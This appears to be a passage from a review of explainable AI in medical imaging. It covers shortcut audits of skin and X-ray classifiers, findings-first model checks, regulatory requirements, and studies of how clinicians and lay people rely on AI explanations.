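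The concepts "neck" and "hair" lowered the probability of cancer. In a further test, OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of cancer to pictures of faces and scalps than to pictures of plain skin, so it might miss a melanoma on the scalp. When the researchers applied the method to chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts, and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

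Janizek and colleagues also tested their method on artificial images. They trained models to treat a feature as evidence against a label, then audited them with images in which the feature and the label went together. Their method identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of trials, while a method that only correlated features with the model's outputs did so in 18%. A hospital that audits a model by correlation alone, using its own images, could blame a scanner mark that the model ignores. But correlation works on any model that returns an answer, while their method needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give. Their method also failed on features defined by their position in the image, where heatmaps work better.

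An earlier audit relied on dermatologists to name the features. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five skin classifiers, two of them smartphone apps. For each classifier, an image generator produced two versions of a picture, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which was which, described the differences in their own words for thousands of images.

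The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the picture was. To check the effect of pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real images. Making the images pinker shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of another, Scanoma, towards malignant. A change of lighting could therefore alter the diagnosis. A heatmap would probably not show this, because a tint covers the whole picture.

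Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict cancer, especially the one trained only on light skin. The generated pairs couldn't show whether skin tone or lighting was responsible. The dermatologists could also report only differences they could see and describe.

### Comparing groups of patients

Some shortcuts are invisible to experts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it. Nobody can describe such a cue or draw it on an image, but a developer can measure the model's performance separately for each group of patients.

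Comparing a pneumothorax classifier's performance on X-rays with and without a chest drain can help show whether it relies on the drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier study in which a classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. They found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. However, software had produced some of the drain labels. The researchers looked at five images and found a drain in three that the software had labelled drain-free, so the true gap may differ.

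They also compared two makes of scanner, using X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.801 on one make and 0.852 on the other, but 0.875 on all the images together. The AUROC compares positive and negative images in pairs, so the model must do better on pairs that mix the scanners than on pairs from the same scanner. The published numbers imply that it ranks about 95% of the mixed pairs correctly.

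Of the 82 positive images, 78 came from the first make of scanner. A model that gives higher scores to everything from that scanner would therefore rank most of the mixed pairs correctly without detecting a pneumothorax. Alternatively, the hospital may have used that scanner for sicker patients, whose X-rays differ in other ways. Pedersen and colleagues say they can't tell from their results on these images what kind of shortcut the model used.

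Comparisons like these need labels for drains, ink and anything else that might matter, and hospitals seldom record them. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes a tool that scores how well skin images match terms physicians use. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of dermatology images and texts. The drain labels show why a sample of such output should be checked by eye.

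### Measuring errors finding by finding

A concept bottleneck makes some faults easier to find because the model lists its findings for every patient, and anyone with expert labels can count how often each finding is right. This kind of check showed that GleasonXAI failed to recognise comedonecrosis, although its overall grades were good. Prototypes can also reveal faults, and they showed that the first version of IAIA-BL was matching healthy tissue.

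A developer can also use the list to locate the failure. For every cancer the model misses, the developer reruns the model's last step, *h*, on the findings *c* that radiologists recorded. If *h*(*c*) is correct, the fault was in perception. If *h*(*c*) is still wrong, either the rule is at fault or the list of findings doesn't contain enough information. Correcting the findings for a single patient works the same way, but doing it for hundreds of patients shows where the errors concentrate.

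The figures below are invented for a findings-first mammography model at two hospitals.

| Measure | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by the model | 20 | 50 |
| Still missed with the radiologists' findings | 12 | 14 |
| Irregular shapes recognised | 90% | 87% |
| Spiculated margins recognised | 88% | 61% |

The rule performs about equally well at both hospitals. Errors in perception account for 8 of the missed cancers at hospital A and 36 at hospital B, and the last row suggests that these errors involve margins. The developer might find that hospital B's software smooths its images, which blurs the fine lines around a mass. Changing the rule would do little good. The developer should also count any cancers that the model found but *h* misses when given the radiologists' findings, since an error in perception sometimes cancels out an error in the rule.

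Breaking results down by hospital, age and breast density soon leaves few cases in each group. If a model recognises 85% of 200 spiculated margins, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, but with only 20 such margins it is about 16. Checking 8 findings in 20 groups also takes 160 comparisons, and about 8 of them would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. A surprising result in a small group therefore needs checking on new cases.

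Several kinds of fault don't show up in these figures:

- The model may name the finding correctly for the wrong reason. If spiculated masses in the test images usually lie in bright tissue, a model that responds to brightness will appear to recognise spiculation.
- Leakage can carry information about the scanner inside a value that still counts as correct once it is rounded to "yes" or "no".
- A sign of cancer that isn't on the list has no error rate.
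- Where experts disagree about a finding, as they do about compressed glands in prostate tissue, a low score may reflect the labels more than the model.

The first two faults arise between the image and the finding. Post-hoc methods can help find them, because a developer can apply these methods to the score for "spiculated" just as well as to the score for "malignant".

### A scorecard for explanations

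An explanation that ships with a product needs testing too. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) propose a scorecard for explanations of medical images. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views or policy. The scorecard describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known limitations, then rates the method on four criteria in a fixed order.

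As an example, one study compared two heatmap methods on a network that detects lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which had one lesion at a known position. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network's internal representation one at a time and measures the effect on the output. Eigen CAM shows the dominant pattern in that representation without measuring its effect on the output.

| Criterion | Question | Test in the worked case | Result |
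|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do similar images get similar explanations? | Lower X-ray dose, rotated images | Maps varied noticeably while accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation match what experts know? | Overlap with the lesion | Ablation CAM did better |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Does it match what the model used? | Randomised weights, hidden regions | Ablation CAM did better |
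| Usefulness | Does it help clinicians do the task? | None, as this requires a study with clinicians | – |

The framework sets no pass marks, so each manufacturer has to choose and justify its own. The first three criteria don't require clinicians, and Lago and colleagues put them first to screen out poor explanations before an expensive study begins.

That order suits explanations for clinicians, the framework's intended users, but it doesn't suit a search for faults. The plausibility stage would discard a heatmap that exposes a shortcut, such as a chest drain. Developers looking for shortcuts should test fidelity first and then examine the implausible heatmaps most closely.

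### Legal requirements

Neither US nor EU law requires a particular form of explanation, such as heatmaps or named findings, for diagnostic imaging software. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a mammography model is still regulated as a device even if it explains its output well. FDA regulations for software that helps diagnose suspicious lesions require a description of the algorithm and its limitations, and a summary of test results that considers confounders such as imaging equipment. In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 classes most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it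 appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses that doesn't include ordinary diagnostic devices. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest, so the 2027 date may no longer apply.

### Combining the two kinds of explanation

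Suppose a company has built a findings-first mammography model and wants to check it before hospitals use it. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Examine the training images.** The company counts the cancers from each hospital and scanner, then tests whether simple image properties give away the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers for this purpose. They found that sharpness and contrast gave away the label in one popular collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.
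2. **Measure the errors in each finding.** Radiologists label shape and margin for test images from several hospitals. The company compares the error rates by hospital, scanner, age and breast density, and runs the last step again on the radiologists' findings.
3. **Look for hidden information.** The company checks whether the model diagnoses cancer more accurately than its stated findings would allow.
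4. **Search for unsuspected influences.** The company ranks thousands of terms by their effect on the diagnosis and on each finding. Radiologists also describe pairs of generated images without knowing which one the model considers malignant.
5. **Edit real images.** Every suspicion becomes a removal test. If the ranking suggests a scanner mark, the company erases the mark and, as a control, an equally large patch elsewhere.
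6. **Repair the model and repeat the tests.** Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a way to collect the examples needed for a repair. From a few images with the fault, software finds its direction in the model's activations and ranks all the other images by how strongly they point that way. People check the top of the list, and the software refits the direction to the corrected labels. The retrained model then goes through steps 2 to 5 again, because it may have found another shortcut.
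7. **Monitor the model in use.** Each hospital records how often the model reports each finding and how often radiologists correct it.

For a prostate-pathology model, the company would compare laboratories, stains and slide scanners, and pathologists would label the glands. Steps 4 and 6 need access to the model's internals, so they are mainly the developer's job. A hospital can do steps 2 and 5 itself if it can run the model on its own images and the model displays its findings. A regulator can ask for the results of all seven steps.

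The findings are particularly useful in the last step because hospitals often don't learn for months or years whether a patient had cancer. If the model normally reports a spiculated margin in 8% of masses, and that rises to 13% in the week after a scanner update, the hospital can investigate at once. If radiologists are also correcting most of the extra findings, the update has probably changed how margins appear in the images, causing the model to misclassify them.

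## Do explanations help people catch a wrong diagnosis?

Tests before release won't find every fault, so some wrong diagnoses will reach clinicians, who may have only the explanation to help them notice the error. Clinicians can follow the AI's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance).

Suppose radiologists read 100 mammograms with an AI that is right about 90 of them. When they see only its diagnosis, they get 81 of those 90 right and 5 of the other 10. Adding an explanation makes them follow the AI more often, so they now get 86 of the 90 right but only 2 of the 10. Their overall accuracy has risen from 86% to 88%, yet they catch fewer than half as many of the AI's mistakes. If *e* is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, the change in overall accuracy is

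$$\Delta=(1-e)\,\Delta_{\text{right}}+e\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the changes on cases the AI gets right and wrong. With an accurate AI, *e* is small, and any explanation that persuades people will raise the average. To find out whether people catch errors, researchers have to report the second change separately.

Ratings of trust, confidence or satisfaction can't replace that figure, because a clinician misled by a bad explanation may report as much trust as one who carefully checked a good one.

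### Lay people judging moles

The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues reports accuracy in this way. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main published figures, as quoted in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those in the 2025 preprint.

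In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph twice, once with the AI's help and once without. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw one of three post-hoc explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a justification that GPT-4V had written for the label.

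The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's unaided judgements.

| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written justification | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The types of assistance that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI. When the AI was wrong, the written justifications reduced accuracy significantly more than the bare prediction did (p = 0.035), but the four types of assistance did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

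The last column depends on how often the AI was wrong. At an error rate of 50%, the formula gives a loss of 3.9 points with written justifications and 3.0 with the bare prediction. Written justifications do better than the bare prediction only if the AI is wrong about fewer than roughly 42% of images. These figures assume that people would respond the same way to a worse AI, although they might learn to distrust it.

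Participants also had trouble telling good justifications from bad ones. When the AI was right, the written justifications helped more than heatmaps or similar images, and this advantage was more noticeable among explanations dermatologists had rated as poor. When the AI was wrong, the written justifications weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

The dysplastic nevus that the classifier mistook for a melanoma shows how this can happen. A lay reader who checks GPT-4V's claim that the two halves don't match will see that the mole is uneven, and may take this as support for the diagnosis. The reader is unlikely to know that harmless moles of this type can be uneven too. Xu and colleagues add that naming a feature such as an irregular border may change how people see an ambiguous image.

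### Primary care physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each of 12 photographs, with up to three suggestions per photograph. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the images. Without help, the physicians' first suggestion was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written justifications least (17.7 points), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

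Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the physicians had little accuracy to lose. They started at 11.5%, whereas the lay people started at 69.7% on their easier task. A physician who would have missed Lyme disease anyway is no less accurate after copying the AI's wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy only slightly, but it is weaker evidence that they recognised the advice as wrong.

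The written justifications did have one benefit for physicians, which was a better sense of when they were likely to be right. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the justifications and 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable even without a gain in accuracy, because a physician who is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

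Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) at the German Cancer Research Center tested explanations that use the criteria dermatologists look for. Their paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes a system that predicts criteria such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria, and a harmless mole otherwise, so the criteria are a built-in explanation. The display also uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to outline where the system found each criterion. The researchers had trained the system to bring these heatmaps closer to areas that dermatologists had marked.

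In the study, 116 clinicians judged images of melanomas and moles first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% when they worked alone.

| Measure | AI diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
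| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 37.0% | 32.1% |

None of these differences between the two kinds of support was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have increased over-reliance considerably but are unlikely to have reduced it much.

However, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, both significant increases. Their trust had little to do with whether the system deserved it. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 6.95 when the system reported high confidence and 6.96 when it reported uncertainty. Trust depended much more on whether the clinician and the system had reached the same diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they had and 4.8 when they had not.

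In principle, this design makes errors easy to catch. If the system calls a mole a melanoma because of two criteria, a dermatologist who rejects either one knows that the rule no longer gives melanoma. But dermatologists often disagree about the criteria, as pathologists do about the findings behind a Gleason pattern. When two dermatologists explained their diagnoses of the same image, the overlap between their chosen criteria averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between dermatologists and the system was about the same, 0.27, so a dermatologist may not see an unexpected criterion as a mistake.

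The follow-up study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and later with the explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). That is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse. The dermatologists had already seen the images when they got the explanations, so familiarity may have contributed to the gain.

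The researchers had also changed the system. To train it on more images, they gave it one output for the diagnosis and another for the criteria, so the explanation was no longer built in. The new system displayed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the old one had displayed all of them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the longer lists in the first study may have confused people.

Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the AI. When it gave only a diagnosis, their gaze stopped an average of 14.2 times per image if they agreed and 19.6 times if they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. So the dermatologists did not simply accept whatever the AI displayed. However, the 2.8-point gain doesn't show whether they caught more errors, because it is an average over right and wrong predictions.

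### X-rays and brain scans

Earlier trials in radiology had cast doubt on heatmaps as a safeguard. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from records and chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heatmaps added, the loss was 9.1 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

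In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues reported in *Radiology* on 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with AI advice. The advice came with either a highlighted region of the X-ray or similar past cases. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with past cases. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with past cases. Compared with past cases, highlighting improved accuracy only when the advice was right.

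Later work focuses more on the opposite mistake, under-reliance. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, describe an experiment in which 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant reviewed every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, that 50 of the participants were radiologists, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

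Rejecting right advice reduced the participants' performance more than following wrong advice did. The proportions of right and wrong advice probably contributed. With 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the right ones and follows 30% of the wrong ones makes 4 mistakes from rejecting right advice and 3 from following wrong advice. Under-reliance can therefore cause more mistakes in total, even if each piece of wrong advice is more likely to lead to a mistake than each piece of right advice.

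The annotations reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult scans that did show bleeding. This matters because a missed bleed can kill, but it is not the same as catching the AI's mistakes. Yesil's headline result is that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to 88%. That figure includes any effect the prediction would have had without annotations.

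### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Step-by-step reasoning from a language model produced a larger gain in accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases, each with a short clinical description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw an answer from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

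The radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The table shows how often the radiologists followed GPT-4. Where it gives a range, the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct.

| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
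| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. Their figures support this when the chain of thought is compared with the list of five, which led to much more over-reliance. They suggest that the list looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. But the radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the chain of thought as with the plain diagnosis. The figures for wrong advice also come from very few cases, since the chain-of-thought advice was wrong in only four of the 20.

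Part of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. Among cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, the chain of thought had no significant advantage. But a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers were correct still favoured the chain of thought. The radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful, even though the list led them to follow far more wrong advice, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to which format was safest.

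### Reading order

Hospitals can choose whether clinicians see the AI's answer before or after they form their own opinion. Xu and colleagues assigned participants to one of these two orders. Those who saw the AI's answer first later judged each image again with the AI's answer hidden, so everyone made two decisions. Final accuracy did not depend on the order in either experiment. But when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first.

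The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first raised their share among lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the AI's answer came with a written justification. Columbia DBMI presents this as the condition in which physicians' resistance to the AI's errors was weakest.

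The evidence for that weak point is thin. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points is about four people. The measure also works poorly on such a hard task. Each physician saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. For lay people, the same calculation gives about 9%.

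Asking clinicians to decide first may also encourage them to ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) covers more than 300 medical professionals who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, in settings that included knee MRI and spinal X-rays. The AI raised their accuracy by only 2 points, and under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

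The better order may therefore depend on what the AI is for. If it is mainly meant to point out bleeds that a tired reader would miss, showing its suggestion second may be too late to help. If the hospital relies on the reader to catch the AI's errors, it is more important that the reader forms an independent opinion first. In Zewe's article, the researchers suggest a compromise in which the clinician proposes a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

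### Expertise

The people who most need help seem to be the most likely to follow bad advice. In the mole experiment, the deferential participants had been right 65.8% of the time without AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more likely to be deferential than the physicians. Because both groups had the same task, this supports the view that expertise protects people from following bad advice, though the measure has the same weakness as before.

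Familiarity with the terms used in an explanation may matter more than years of practice. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best of all with the bare diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when an explanation was added. The 2025 study measured experience in years as a dermatologist and found no correlation with the benefit from explanations. A dermatologist of 20 years who seldom uses a dermatoscope may not know what "pseudopods" look like, and so may be unable to judge whether the system has found any.

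Experts can also gain less because they need less help. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The radiologists were already right about most of the cases, so the advice had little room to improve their accuracy. The effect of AI assistance also varies within a specialty. Harvard DBMI's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes research in which it improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

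### Post-hoc and built-in explanations compared

None of these experiments gave the same readers both a post-hoc and a built-in explanation of the same cases. The available evidence comes from comparing one kind of explanation at a time with the prediction alone.

| Explanation | Does the diagnosis depend on it? | Overall accuracy | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written justification for lay people (Xu and colleagues) | No | +2.9 points, not significant | Accuracy fell by 6.5 points more |
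| Criteria from a separate output (Chanda and colleagues, 2025) | No | +2.8 points | – |
| Chain of thought (Spitzer and colleagues) | Possibly | +7.2 points | Followed about as often |
| Criteria that decide the diagnosis (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) | Yes | +0.9 points, not significant | Followed about 5 points more often, not significant |

The rows differ in readers, tasks and AI systems, so they can't be used to rank the explanations. They show that a built-in explanation doesn't automatically help clinicians catch errors. The largest gains in accuracy came from explanations that the AI's diagnosis didn't depend on, or may not have.

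Built-in prototypes have had mixed results too. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype-based model that estimates fetal age from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced the average error of ten sonographers from 23.5 to 15.7 days. When the sonographers also saw the prototypes, their confidence rose but their trust and reliance did not, and some did worse than with the predictions alone.

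A direct comparison would need a single model, such as the findings-first mammography system, so that every radiologist gets the same predictions. Researchers could show radiologists a prediction alone, with a heatmap, with a written justification, or with the findings that produced it. In a fifth condition, the radiologists could correct the findings and see the diagnosis recomputed. The ability to make such corrections may be the main practical advantage of a built-in explanation, but the clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study saw the criteria and could not correct them.

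The test set should include two kinds of wrong diagnosis. In the first, the model misreads a finding, for example by calling a spiculated margin circumscribed. The list of findings should help here because the radiologist can see the mistake. In the second, the findings are right but leakage or a poor rule leads to the wrong diagnosis. A correct list could then make over-reliance worse, because every item the radiologist checks would suggest that the model is working properly.
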